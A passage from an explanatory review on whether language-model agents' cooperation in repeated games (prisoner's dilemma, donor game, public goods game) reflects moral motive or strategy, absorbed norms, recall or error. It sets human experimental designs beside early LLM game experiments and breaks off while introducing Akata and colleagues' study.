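# Whether language-model agents' cooperation in repeated games reflects moral motive

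## What are the games, and what could explain cooperation in them?

Since 2023, researchers have had language models play games that economists and biologists use to study cooperation among people and animals. In each game, a player can give up some of its own payoff so that others benefit, or it can give up nothing and still benefit from what others give. Language models have often chosen to give, sometimes more readily than people do. Whether this has anything to do with morality is an open question, as one result illustrates. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) told five models that a prisoner's dilemma would last ten rounds. Four of the five still cooperated in the tenth round, when defecting would have earned them more and nobody could retaliate. Only GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, defected.

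An agent could cooperate in the final round out of concern for the other player. It could also cooperate out of habit, because it recalls what people have written about a famous game, or because it fails to notice that the round is the last. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing exactly what each game rewards and what kind of system is playing it.

### The players

A language-model agent is a language model that receives a situation in text and whose output the experimenter treats as its action. In their main experiment, Pal and colleagues described "an interaction with another agent" to the model, listed the points for each combination of two options, L and R, gave both players' choices in the previous round, and asked for a single letter without explanation. The model carries nothing over from one query to the next except what the prompt repeats.

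The points are only numbers in that text. Nobody pays them out, and in experiments of this kind they do not change the model. Whether an agent treats them as worth having depends on its training and on the prompt's wording, which varies between experiments. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, told their agents that the goal was to finish with as many units as possible. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, deliberately left out any goal. Pal and colleagues' prompt defines the final reward as the sum of all points but does not ask the model to maximise it. An agent that gives points away has therefore ignored an instruction in the first experiment but not in the other two.

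To build these models, developers first train a base model only to predict what comes next in enormous amounts of text, most of it written by people. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant using example instructions, people's preferences between answers, or rewards for good results. A reasoning model also learns to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. A model could acquire a tendency to cooperate at any of these stages.

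### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation. In early 1950, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* recounts, they persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in succession. The story about prison sentences came later, from the mathematician Albert Tucker. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and in the most common version they earn these points:

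| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Player defects** | 5 | 1 |

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) gives the usual names for the four payoffs: the temptation T (5), the reward for joint cooperation R (3), the punishment for joint defection P (1) and the sucker's payoff S (0). Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. Researchers often also require 2R > T + S (here 6 > 5), so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating.

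In a one-shot game, defection dominates because it earns 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. It gives each player 1 point, while mutual cooperation would give each 3.

Most recent models defect in this bare form of the game. Pal and colleagues had each of their models play the one-shot version 50 times, stating that no further interaction would follow. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated, Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated 8 times, and Llama 3.3 70B cooperated all 50 times. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) covers nine models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, and all except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. These results make cooperation in the last of ten rounds harder to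 explain, because a round that both players know is the last has the same payoffs as a one-shot game and no further rounds after it.

Repetition changes the calculation as long as nobody knows which round is the last. Suppose that after every round another follows with probability δ, the continuation probability. Suppose also that the other player uses grim trigger: cooperate until the partner defects once, then defect for good. A player who always cooperates with this partner expects 3 points now, 3δ from the next round, 3δ² from the one after, and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects now gets 5 at once and then 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ) in all. Cooperation pays at least as well when

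3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2. For other payoffs, the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P). With a continuation probability of 0.9, the cooperator expects 30 points and the defector 14. At 0.25, the cooperator expects 4 and the defector about 5.3. At exactly 1/2, where the game lasts two rounds on average, both expect 6.

Above the threshold, cooperation can be an equilibrium, but it may not arise, because constant defection by both players is an equilibrium too. People also take time to respond to the threshold. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers with 2,415 participants and estimated first-round cooperation for a game with somewhat less temptation than the one above. In the first repeated game that people played, increasing the continuation probability from 0.105 to 0.895 raised cooperation only from about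 49 to 62 per cent. By their fifteenth, as people learned the incentive by playing, the same change raised it from about 20 to 81 per cent. A language-model agent that responds weakly to the continuation probability may therefore resemble a human beginner, and the weak response alone is poor evidence that its cooperation comes from a moral motive.

A known last round undoes the argument for cooperation. Nothing follows that round, so defecting in it earns a higher payoff. If both players foresee this, cooperating in the round before brings no later benefit either, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, runs back to round one. Backward induction requires each player to predict the other's reasoning, whereas defecting in the final round earns more whatever a player believes about the other, as Pal and colleagues point out.

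The theoretical prediction depends on the game length the players know about, which may differ from the length the experimenter has fixed. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects its first version, which said that game lengths were drawn at random. In fact, every game ran for 15 rounds, and the prompts disclosed nothing about length. The models cooperated in roughly 89 to 95 per cent of their choices right through round 15. Theory would have called for defection throughout if the ending had been announced, but because it was not, the models' cooperation is compatible with sound self-interested play.

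Grim trigger is one of several strategies that researchers use as landmarks. Most of them look back only one round, and the supplement by Pal and colleagues sets them out as five decisions:

| Strategy | First round | After both cooperated | After only the other defected | After only the player defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
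| Always defect | defect | defect | defect | defect | defect |
| Tit-for-tat | cooperate | cooperate | defect | cooperate | defect |
| Generous tit-for-tat | cooperate | cooperate | usually defect | cooperate | usually defect |
| Grim trigger | cooperate | cooperate | defect | defect | defect |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | cooperate | cooperate | defect | defect | cooperate |
| Forgiver | cooperate | cooperate | defect | cooperate | cooperate |

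Tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move. Two tit-for-tat players who have both defected keep defecting, but Forgiver breaks this cycle by offering cooperation again. Win-stay-lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, repeats its last choice after earning 5 or 3 and switches after earning 1 or 0, so it keeps exploiting a partner who never retaliates. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), the fixed opponents also include suspicious tit-for-tat, which opens with a defection, and gradual, which punishes with longer and longer runs of defection.

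These names describe only behavior. A trader protecting a profitable relationship and a person with a strong sense of fairness could both follow tit-for-tat exactly.

### The donor game

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player can retaliate against a partner who defects. In the donor game, players can't do this because their partners change. Each round pairs players at random and makes one of them the donor. The donor can pay a cost c to give the recipient a larger benefit b, or do nothing. If everyone gives, everyone gains over time, but each donor saves c by refusing.

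What can keep giving alive is reputation. In a well-known model by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, each player has an image score that rises with every gift and falls with every refusal, and donors give only to recipients whose score is high enough. This is indirect reciprocity: one helps someone because others who learn of it may help later. Vallinder and Hughes state the condition under which the rule holds up against players who never give:

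qb > c,

where q is the probability that a donor knows the recipient's record. Refusing saves c today, but a later donor who knows of the refusal will withhold b.

Their own experiment uses a graded version in which agents start with 10 units and decide how much to give up, and the recipient receives double that amount. Since b equals 2c, the simple formula requires q above 1/2. No two agents meet twice, which rules out direct reciprocity, in which the recipient returns the favour. The agents do not know how many rounds there will be.

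The donor game becomes a prisoner's dilemma when two players decide at the same time whether to donate to each other. The payoffs are then T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. The grim-trigger threshold (T − R)/(T − P) equals c/b, so a player gains by cooperating when δb > c, meaning that the favour is likely enough to be returned. The reputation condition has the same form, with the chance of knowing the record in place of δ, the chance of meeting again.

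Vallinder and Hughes describe a weakness in image scoring. In a population where everyone gives, players who give to anyone earn as much as those who check records first. If the indiscriminate givers take over, nobody punishes refusal and free riders can spread. More stable norms also take into account whom a donor refused, and don't lower the donor's reputation if the recipient deserved the refusal. Under such a norm, cooperation sometimes requires withholding help, and counting donations alone would mistake those refusals for failures to cooperate.

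### The public goods game

The public goods game extends the problem to a group. Each of N players receives an endowment e and decides how much of it to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by a factor m, greater than 1 but smaller than N, and divides the result equally among all players, whatever each has put in. A player who contributes x therefore earns

(e − x) + m × (sum of all contributions) / N.

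Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues use seven agents, 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. If all seven contribute everything, the pool of 140 grows to 224 and each agent receives 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. Now let one agent hold back while the other six contribute in full: the pool of 120 grows to 192, every agent receives about 27.4, and the one who held back has about 47.4 with its untouched endowment. Each contributed token returns only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to the agent who gave it, so contributing nothing pays best in a single round no matter what the others do. (The payoffs of 52 and 40 in their paper include 20 further tokens that agents could spend on rewarding or punishing one another.)

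Cooperation here is a matter of degree. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call an agent a high contributor if it contributes 15 or more tokens and a free rider if it contributes 5 or fewer. Human groups typically start out fairly generous and contribute less in later rounds.

### Four explanations

The strategic explanation is that an agent cooperates because cooperation raises its own score. The agent need not calculate this explicitly, as long as its choices depend on which action would score higher. Such an agent should cooperate less when the game is likely to end soon, and should not cooperate in a one-shot game or in a round it recognises as the last.

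The absorbed-norm explanation is that models cooperate out of a habit learned in training. Human writing often praises fairness and returning favours, and post-training rewards answers that people find helpful and considerate. Pal and colleagues mention this possibility when reviewing an earlier experiment, in which GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote similar strategies whether the prompt asked for a neutral or a cooperative attitude. Fine-tuning may have given the models a cooperative bias, or they may have been poor at telling the two attitudes apart.

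Recall is a narrower explanation, in which the agent recognises the game and reproduces what people have written about it. A Google Scholar search for "prisoner's dilemma" in 2018 returned 49,600 results, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Much of that literature recommends reciprocity, partly because tit-for-tat won the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980. Pal and colleagues avoided the game's usual vocabulary partly to prevent recall, but they kept Axelrod's payoffs in most of their experiments. A model could recognise the game from the numbers 3, 0, 5 and 1 alone, so neutral labels make recall less likely but don't rule it out.

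Finally, a moral motive is a disposition to cooperate for the sake of others, or because it is right, whether or not the agent gains. Having one takes more than behaving kindly, because the agent must remain disposed to cooperate even when doing so leaves it worse off. This definition does not require feelings or consciousness, although some philosophers would say that nothing can act for another's sake without them.

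### One act, several motives

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone, even a child, the same fair price. His conduct conforms to duty, but that does not show that he acts from duty, because honest dealing is good for trade and self-interest would have led him to the same price.

Kant's shopkeeper charges a fair price because it is good for business. Three other shopkeepers might charge the same price for different reasons: one out of habit, because his father did; one because he read in a manual that successful shops do; and one because he would think it shameful to cheat a child. A stranger who is passing through and will never tell anyone what he paid gives the calculating shopkeeper a reason to overcharge. The other three may all still charge the stranger the fair price, so this test cannot tell them apart. The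 last round of a repeated game has the same limitation. Cooperation there is evidence against calculation, but it does not show whether the agent acted from habit, learned advice or conscience.

A second reason for care is that biologists use the word "altruism" without reference to motives. In *Unto Others* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson distinguish evolutionary from psychological altruism. Behaviour is altruistic in the evolutionary sense if it lowers the actor's own reproductive success and raises that of others. A person is altruistic in the psychological sense if she wants another's good for its own sake, not as a means to her own. Either can occur without the other. A bee that dies defending its hive can be an evolutionary altruist without wanting anything for anyone. A mother who cares only about her child's welfare is a psychological altruist,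 but her care is not altruistic in the evolutionary sense because it helps her own genes survive.

The conditions δ ≥ 1/2 and qb > c belong on the evolutionary side of this distinction. They specify when a reciprocating strategy can avoid being displaced by free riders in a population where higher payoffs lead to more descendants or more imitators. We can't infer from them what motivates an individual who follows the strategy. Evolution favors parental love, for example, but that doesn't mean parents are calculating.

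The same holds for Vallinder and Hughes's agents. After each generation, the half with the most resources survives, and new agents see the survivors' strategies before writing their own. If generous strategies spread, selection explains why they spread, but not why a model wrote one in the first place. Whether cooperation benefits an agent or looks selfless does not settle whether the agent has a moral motive.

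### Which explanations can hold together

The strategic explanation and the moral motive concern what an agent's choice depends on, while absorbed norms and recall concern where the choice came from, so several of them can be true at once. A model may have learned tit-for-tat from books about Axelrod's tournaments and use it to raise its score, which would make its play both recalled and strategic. A norm absorbed from human text might likewise amount to a moral motive. Children also learn decency from others, and whether such an origin matters is a question for theories of moral worth. Absorbed norms and recall can also operate together, but an experimenter can tell them apart by disguising the game so well that the model no longer recognises it. Cooperation should then continue if it comes from a general habit, but not if it depends on recall.

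An agent may have both strategic and moral motives, though only one can be the complete explanation of a given choice. When cooperating raises the agent's own total payoff, either motive could be enough to produce it. The two lead to different choices only when cooperating lowers that payoff.

Even there, error remains an alternative to all four explanations. An agent that aims for a high score can overlook that the game is ending, especially if it has to answer with one letter. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o cooperated in the last of ten rounds but never in the one-shot game. Concern for the other player explains this difference only with a further assumption, such as loyalty to a partner who had cooperated nine times. Overlooking the ending, or continuing out of habit, explains it with fewer assumptions.

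## How can a moral motive be told apart from strategy?

*Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation* (Reuben and Suetens, 2011) reports that people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperated 48 per cent of the time when more rounds were to come, but only 15 per cent when they knew the round was the last. The drop could mean that most of them had been cooperating for gain, but some may have been conditional cooperators, who are willing to cooperate whenever their partner does, even with nothing to gain from it. A conditional cooperator who expects the partner to defect in the last round will defect too, so a group of conditional cooperators who are pessimistic about one another could produce the same two percentages as a group of people who cooperate only for gain.

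A cooperation rate therefore depends on both what players want and what they expect of each other. It also averages over different people, so 50 per cent may mean that everyone cooperates half the time, or that half the players always cooperate and the other half never do. Economists and psychologists have devised experiments to identify the motives behind the rate. They remove future rounds, fix what a player expects, change who benefits, or hide the choice from others. An experimenter can run most of these tests on a language model by changing a few lines of the prompt, but two difficulties arise that affect experiments on people much less.

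### Taking away the future

The simplest test compares people who will meet again with people who won't. Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had every participant make 200 choices. The "Partners" played 20 games of ten rounds, keeping the same partner throughout each game. The "Strangers" played 200 one-shot games. Participants in two other groups had a chance of facing a computer that played tit-for-tat, 50 per cent in one group and 0.1 per cent in the other.

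The experiment used computers to test a theory that the economist David Kreps and three colleagues had published in 1982. According to the theory, even a selfish player can gain by cooperating in the early rounds of a game with a known end if the partner might be a genuine cooperator, because defecting early would end a profitable run. If people reason this way, they should cooperate more when they have a better chance of meeting a cooperative computer, and they did. According to the online appendix in which Embrey and colleagues review the experiment, cooperation was highest in the group with the 50 per cent chance and lowest among the Strangers. By the end of the sessions, every group except the Strangers cooperated more than 60 per cent of the time in the first round and less than 10 per cent in the last.

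Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed the raw data for the Partners, a group of only 14 people. These people were learning when cooperation was to their advantage, so between their first and twentieth games, first-round cooperation rose from 36 to 86 per cent and last-round cooperation fell from 14 per cent to zero.

The Strangers never stopped cooperating altogether, although they cooperated less than 30 per cent of the time in the final ten games. Andreoni and Miller concluded that the population contains a significant number of "altruistic types". Confusion is an unlikely explanation, because two hundred games give people ample time to notice that defection earns more. Habit is harder to exclude. The published abstract defines "homemade altruism" as a natural tendency to cooperate that people bring from outside the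 laboratory. That definition fits a habit of politeness as well as it fits concern for the other player.

Embrey and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which students at New York University played 20 or 30 games of either four or eight rounds and always knew how many rounds a game would last. In the version most favourable to cooperation, with eight rounds and a low temptation to defect, first-round cooperation rose from about 80 per cent in the first fifteen games to 88 per cent in the later ones, while last-round cooperation fell from 9 to 3 per cent. Most players came to use a threshold strategy, cooperating as long as their partner did and then defecting from some chosen round onwards. With experience they chose earlier rounds, as backward induction would suggest, but the change was slow.

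Not everyone learns this. In a 2017 experiment by Mao and colleagues, summarised by Embrey and colleagues, 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. About 40 per cent behaved as conditional cooperators who never defected first, even though they earned considerably less by doing so. These people are the best candidates for a motive other than gain, and an average over all 94 would have hidden their behaviour.

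### Fixing what the player expects

Reuben and Suetens removed expectations from the choice. They recruited 180 people at Tilburg University and paired each "first mover" with a "second mover". After every period, the game had a 60 per cent chance of continuing. In the main treatment, the second mover stated in advance what she would do in each of four cases, depending on whether the first mover cooperated or defected and whether the game continued or ended. The computer then applied her answer for the case that occurred. A second mover who plans to cooperate when the partner has cooperated and the game is over can't be doing so to benefit from later periods, and she doesn't need to guess what the partner will do.

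The plans of the 30 second movers in this treatment divided as follows:

| Second mover's plan | If the game continues | If the game ends | Share of plans | Share of all cooperative acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional defection | defect | defect | 44% | none |
| Reputation building | copy the first mover | defect | 33% | 57% |
| Strong reciprocity | copy the first mover | copy the first mover | 6% | 14% |
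| Unconditional cooperation | cooperate | cooperate | 5% | 17% |
| Other plans | mixed | mixed | 13% | about 12% |

More than half of the second movers' cooperation thus came from people who planned to stop once it could no longer benefit them. In the choices players actually made, cooperation fell by 32.9 percentage points at the end of the game. The design makes it possible to attribute 18.6 points of this drop to first movers who expected, with good reason, that second movers would defect, and 13.6 points to second movers who had been cooperating strategically.

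The payoffs were 33, 22, 15 and 10, so the grim-trigger threshold for cooperation is (33 − 22)/(33 − 15), or about 0.61, just above the continuation probability of 0.60. Players who all knew each other to be selfish therefore should not have cooperated. Reputation building made sense only because some partners might be genuine reciprocators, and even then it earned almost exactly what constant defection did (48.0 points against 48.1). Strong reciprocity made up 5.6 per cent of plans, but so did defecting while the game continued and reciprocating only when it ended, which neither strategy nor kindness explains well. With only 30 second movers, a share of 5.6 per cent is weak evidence.

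Surprising players with a second game can also help separate moral motive from strategy. In *Does Instrumental Reciprocity Crowd out Prosocial Behavior?*, Johnsen and Kvaløy (2014) used a trust game, in which one person hands over money and the other decides how much to give back. Some pairs knew that they would play twice. The others learned of the second game only after the first, so they could not have been kind in the first game in order to profit from the second.

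### Changing who benefits

Someone who cooperates for another person's sake should care how much that person gains. *Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity* (Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter, 2014) tested this with a veto game. In each period, a computer draws a payoff between −100 and 100 for each of two players, and the two payoffs never sum to less than zero. If either player vetoes the pair of payoffs, both get zero. Approving a loss for oneself is a favour to the other player, who always gains at least as much as the approving player loses.

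The design separates three reasons for doing favours. A player who expects favours in return should accept losses up to some limit, regardless of how much the other player gains. An altruist should accept a larger loss when the other player gains more. A player who repays kindness should decide based on how the other player has behaved so far. Cabral and colleagues call the first motive instrumental reciprocity and the third intrinsic reciprocity.

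In the 2011 working paper by Cabral and colleagues, the choices of 98 of the 132 participants depended on their own payoff but not detectably on the other player's. Another 26 responded to both payoffs, and 8 fitted no category. The limits on the losses people would accept also suggest self-interest. People who kept one partner for all ten games accepted losses of up to about 19 points on average, while those who changed partners between games accepted no more than 10 to 13. The published version still concludes that favours were mostly selfish and forward-looking, but adds that past kindness has a subtler influence.

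Ignoring the other player's gain is good evidence against altruism, but weaker evidence against moral motives in general. A person might believe she ought to do a favour whenever it means giving up less than a certain amount, however much the recipient gains. In the veto game, her choices would look just like those of a calculating player.

Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014), in *Who cooperates in repeated games*, measured altruism in one game and cooperation in another. Their 278 participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which cooperating cost 2 units and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the group. Each round was followed by another with probability 7/8, and the computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. Afterwards each participant played a dictator game, dividing 6 dollars with someone from a later experiment who had no say in the split.

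People who were more generous in the dictator game cooperated more in the repeated game only in the group where the partner received 3 units. Without errors, self-interest could have supported cooperation even in that group, since δb (7/8 × 3, or about 2.6) exceeds the cost of 2. But with moves reversed at random, constant defection was the only equilibrium. In the other groups, where self-interest could support cooperation, generous people cooperated no more than selfish ones, and selfish people were, if anything, slightly less likely to defect constantly. A large majority of participants rated their own long-term earnings as a more important reason for cooperating than helping the partner or doing what was morally right.

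Self-reports deserve some caution, and Dreber and colleagues note that giving in dictator games changes with details such as whether the experimenter can see who gave what. Still, their main result fits the earlier argument that altruists and egoists choose differently only when cooperation is not in the egoist's interest.

### Hiding the choice

People can also behave well to look good, sometimes in their own eyes. *In a Very Different Voice* (1997), by the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues, describes an experiment in which people assigned two tasks, one with a chance of winning prizes and one dull, to themselves and another participant they would never meet. They could flip a coin in private to decide. About half did, and roughly nine in ten of those gave themselves the better task, though an honest coin would have given it to about half of them. In a later study by the same group,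 people who flipped the coin in front of a mirror divided the tasks fairly. Batson took the pattern as evidence of moral hypocrisy, a wish to appear moral without making the sacrifice that being moral requires.

In that experiment, the frequency over many flips proves cheating, though no individual flip does. The same method would suit language models, because an experimenter can repeat a prompt thousands of times. It is less clear what counts as being unobserved for a model. The experimenter can state in the prompt that nobody will see the choice, but the model can't check this, and the statement itself may suggest to the model that it is being tested.

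Ignoring social pressure leads to a similar error. *Rethinking Reciprocity* (Malmendier, te Velde and Weber, 2014) describes a double-dictator game with sorting, in which people can avoid the situation where they would be expected to share. The results show that researchers substantially overestimate fairness and altruism when they leave out external motives such as social pressure. By analogy, a prompt that hints at which answer would be the nice one may make a model seem kinder than it is.

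### What each explanation predicts

The same kinds of test apply to all four explanations set out earlier. Each row of the table describes a change to one feature of a game in which the agent has so far cooperated.

| Change | Strategic | Absorbed norm | Recall | Moral motive | What it separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent knows which round is last | defects in that round | keeps cooperating | follows remembered advice, often to defect | keeps cooperating with a cooperative partner | strategy from norm and from moral motive |
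| The partner is a stranger who will not return | defects | cooperates, perhaps less than with an acquaintance | gives the textbook answer for one-shot games: defect | cooperates | strategy from norm and from moral motive; recall from both |
| Nobody else learns of the choice | defects if reputation was the reason | little change, unless the habit is to look good | no change | no change | reputation-seeking from the other three |
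| The cost to the agent rises | stops when the cost exceeds the expected return | little change | no change while the game stays recognisable | may fall, but not at the point where cooperation stops paying | strategy from the other three |
| Only the other's benefit rises | no change | little change, unless the norm itself weighs benefits | no change | rises if the motive is concern for others; may not if it is duty | concern for others from strategy and recall |
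| The labels change | no change | changes if the new words evoke another norm | changes if the agent no longer recognises the game | no change while it is clear who gains and who loses | recall from strategy and from moral motive |
| The prompt asks for the highest score | no change | falls if obedience is the stronger habit | moves towards textbook play | unclear, since the agent may think it right to obey | little by itself |

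Only part of this table is based on the experiments with people. The strategic prediction for a known last round comes from Reuben and Suetens, and the strategic prediction for strangers follows from the payoffs. The contrast between strategy and altruism in the row on the other's benefit comes from Cabral and colleagues. The remaining entries, including everything under absorbed norm and recall, are inferences from the definitions of the four explanations. The entries describe tendencies, and an agent with mixed motives may not match any column.

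To test concern for others, an experimenter has to raise only the recipient's benefit. If the benefit rises for both players, as it does between the groups of Dreber and colleagues, future favours also become more valuable, so a strategic agent should cooperate more too. The cleanest test is a one-shot game in which the agent gives up 2 points to help, and the recipient gets 3 in one prompt and 30 in another. An agent that helps equally often in both is not weighing the recipient's good, though it may still be acting on a duty to help.

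Disguising the game tests for recall only if the new wording carries no moral message. If the new story is about rival firms, the agent may stop cooperating because it has switched from a norm of friendship to one of competition, and the results would look the same as if it had failed to recognise the game. Researchers can distinguish recall from an absorbed norm better by using several unfamiliar stories with the same social meaning than by relabelling the game once.

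No row in the table separates an absorbed norm from a moral motive. Human writing includes advice to keep faith with partners and to be kind when no one is watching, and the idea that help matters more when it does more good. A model that had absorbed all of this would pass every test that a morally motivated agent passes. Cases where the usual act harms the person it normally helps come closest to separating the two. If an agent learns that the points it normally gives away will be deducted from the recipient's total, concern for the recipient should stop it from giving. An agent with only a crude habit of generosity might keep giving, although one with a more flexible habit would also stop.

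### Obedience and misunderstanding

In Reuben and Suetens's experiment, ten points were worth €1.50. A second mover who returned cooperation in the last period received 22 points instead of 33, giving up €1.65. The experimenters did not have to tell her to want the money. A language model has no such use for points, which creates a confound that experiments with paid participants mostly avoid.

If the prompt tells the agent to score as high as possible, an agent that defects is following instructions, like a lawyer who bargains hard for a client, so its defection is poor evidence of selfishness. If the prompt names no goal, the agent may have no stake in the points at all. Giving them away would then be no sacrifice, so cooperation without a stated goal is poor evidence of altruism.

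It helps to run one version of the game that gives the agent a goal, one that gives it none, and a third that asks for the highest joint score. The differences in the agent's behavior across versions measure how far it follows instructions, and the version without a goal shows what it does by default. To learn whether the agent would give something up for another player, an experimenter would need to find an outcome that the model reliably pursues without being told to, and then make cooperation compete with it. Offering points doesn't guarantee such a conflict, because the model may not pursue them unless told to.

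The second confound is competence, since an agent may cooperate because it failed to see that defection pays. People make this mistake too, but practice corrects much of it. In the experiment by Embrey and colleagues, last-round cooperation across all versions fell from 8.0 per cent in the first fifteen games to 3.6 per cent in the later ones. Anyone who looked only at the early games would overestimate how many people were willing to cooperate with nothing to gain. A language model gets no such practice unless the prompt includes its earlier games.

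*Facing the Grim Truth* reports an experiment in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against robots. Cognitive differences between the players predicted how close they came to the best strategy, while non-cognitive differences predicted a persistent bias towards cooperation. Since a robot doesn't benefit from cooperation, concern for the partner is unlikely to explain that bias. Players can apparently cooperate more than is in their own interest without being altruists.

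Comprehension questions are a partial safeguard. Reuben and Suetens required participants to answer some before playing, and researchers can likewise ask a model to calculate the payoff of each option and name the last round. Correct answers show that the model can do the arithmetic, but it may not do so when it has to reply with a single letter. Reversing the payoffs, so that the option it has been choosing no longer helps anyone, shows whether its choices depend on the payoffs at all.

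Telling a model to maximise its score reveals little about whether it is selfish, but it helps test whether the model can find the profitable move. If the model defects in the last round with that instruction and cooperates in the same round without it, inability is no longer a good explanation for the cooperation. The remaining explanations are habit, recall, indifference to the points and concern for the other player.

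## How do language-model agents play the iterated prisoner's dilemma?

Prompts in two of the first experiments with language models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas instructed the model to earn as much as possible and gave it a personality. Guo (2023), in *GPT in Game Theory Experiments*, had copies of GPT-4 play each other for five rounds. Mutual cooperation paid each player $200 and mutual defection $100, while a lone defector received $300 and the other player received nothing. The prompt gave each copy the goal of maximising its total payoff and instructed it to pretend to be a human with three traits: "payoff maximization", "strategic thinking" and either "fairness concern" or "selfishness". It also labelled the options "cooperate" and "defect" and included the number of rounds left.

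Developers have since replaced all the models in the 2023 and 2024 experiments, so the results describe only older models. The experiments' designs still matter because they revealed ambiguities that remain with newer models.

### Prompted personalities

Cooperation depended heavily on whether Guo's prompt made a player fair or selfish. Over 100 games, two fair players cooperated in 99.4 per cent of their choices and two selfish players in 9.1 per cent. When a fair player met a selfish one, the pair cooperated in only 18.9 per cent, because the fair player soon stopped cooperating. After cooperating with a partner who defected, a fair player cooperated again 2.3 per cent of the time and a selfish player 5.2 per cent, too small a difference to tell from those rounds alone which player had the fairness prompt. After defecting against a partner who cooperated, however, a fair player returned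 to cooperating 75 per cent of the time and a selfish player 10 per cent.

Guo also asked each agent to write down its reasoning and used GPT-4 to sort the answers. In the first four rounds, the reasoning for more than 95 per cent of cooperative choices included the idea that cooperating now would encourage the partner to cooperate later. Fewer than 20 per cent included any concern for the partner's payoff. This seems to fit the strategic explanation, but the fair players kept cooperating in the fifth round, when there were no later rounds to influence. In about 80 per cent of the 207 cases of last-round cooperation, the reasoning contained a clear mistake, such as the belief that defecting might provoke the other player to defect in the same round. An agent would behave this way if it pursued its own payoff but reasoned badly, or if it was fair by habit and gave a poor argument for it afterwards.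 Because the prompt asked for fairness, the experiment can't show whether GPT-4 would have been fair without that instruction.

In an experiment the same year, Philip Brookins and Jason DeBacker gave GPT-3.5 no such role. Phelps and Russell (2024) report in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* that the model played more fairly and more cooperatively than people had in earlier experiments. The game was one-shot, which makes strategy a less likely explanation for the cooperation, but habit, recall and error remain possible. The finding does not hold for most of the newer models that Pal and colleagues tested, which defect in one-shot games.

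Phelps and Russell tested three releases of GPT-3.5 from 2023. Their prompt described a study of investment choices with a partner waiting in the next room, and said that there would be six rounds and that the goal was to earn as much money as possible. Payoffs were $7, $5, $3 and $0. A sentence before these instructions gave the model a role, such as a "selfless philanthropist" or a "ruthless equities trader". The control prompts called the model a helpful assistant or a participant in a psychology experiment, or gave it no role. Each of the 450 simulated participants played against four scripted partners: one that always cooperated, one that always defected, one that played tit-for-tat starting with cooperation, and one that played tit-for-tat starting with defection. The participants also played a dictator game.

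| Role | Cooperation in the repeated game | Share given in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 67% | 44% |
| Cooperative | 62% | 38% |
| Control | 56% | 18% |
| Selfish | 41% | 5% |
| Competitive | 34% | 3% |

The personas ranked in the expected order in both games. Without a persona, GPT-3.5 behaved much like the cooperative personas in the repeated game but gave away much less than they did in the dictator game, where nobody could repay it. That difference could equally come from strategy or from a habit of getting along with partners that doesn't extend to giving money away.

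The altruistic personas come closest to what a moral motive predicts. In the newest of the three releases, they cooperated at least 75 per cent of the time with every partner, even one that always defected. In the earlier releases, they cooperated less when the partner was uncooperative. But the prompt had just described the model as selfless, so the result establishes that GPT-3.5 could portray an altruist. Phelps and Russell go further, arguing that a model has no intrinsic behaviour, only a range of characters that different prompts bring out. If they are right, it makes little sense to ask whether the model itself has a moral motive. The control group weakens their argument somewhat, since it shows that the model has at least a default behaviour, which is what most users encounter.

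### What GPT-4 did after one defection

Akata, Schulz and colleagues assigned the models no roles in *Playing repeated games with large language models*. They released a preprint in 2023 and published a version with more models and human players in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. The prompt named the options J and F, listed the payoffs, announced ten rounds and set no goal. Mutual cooperation paid 8 points and mutual defection 5, while a lone defector received 10 and its partner 0. The models played one another and three simple programs: one always cooperated, one always defected, and one defected only in the first round.

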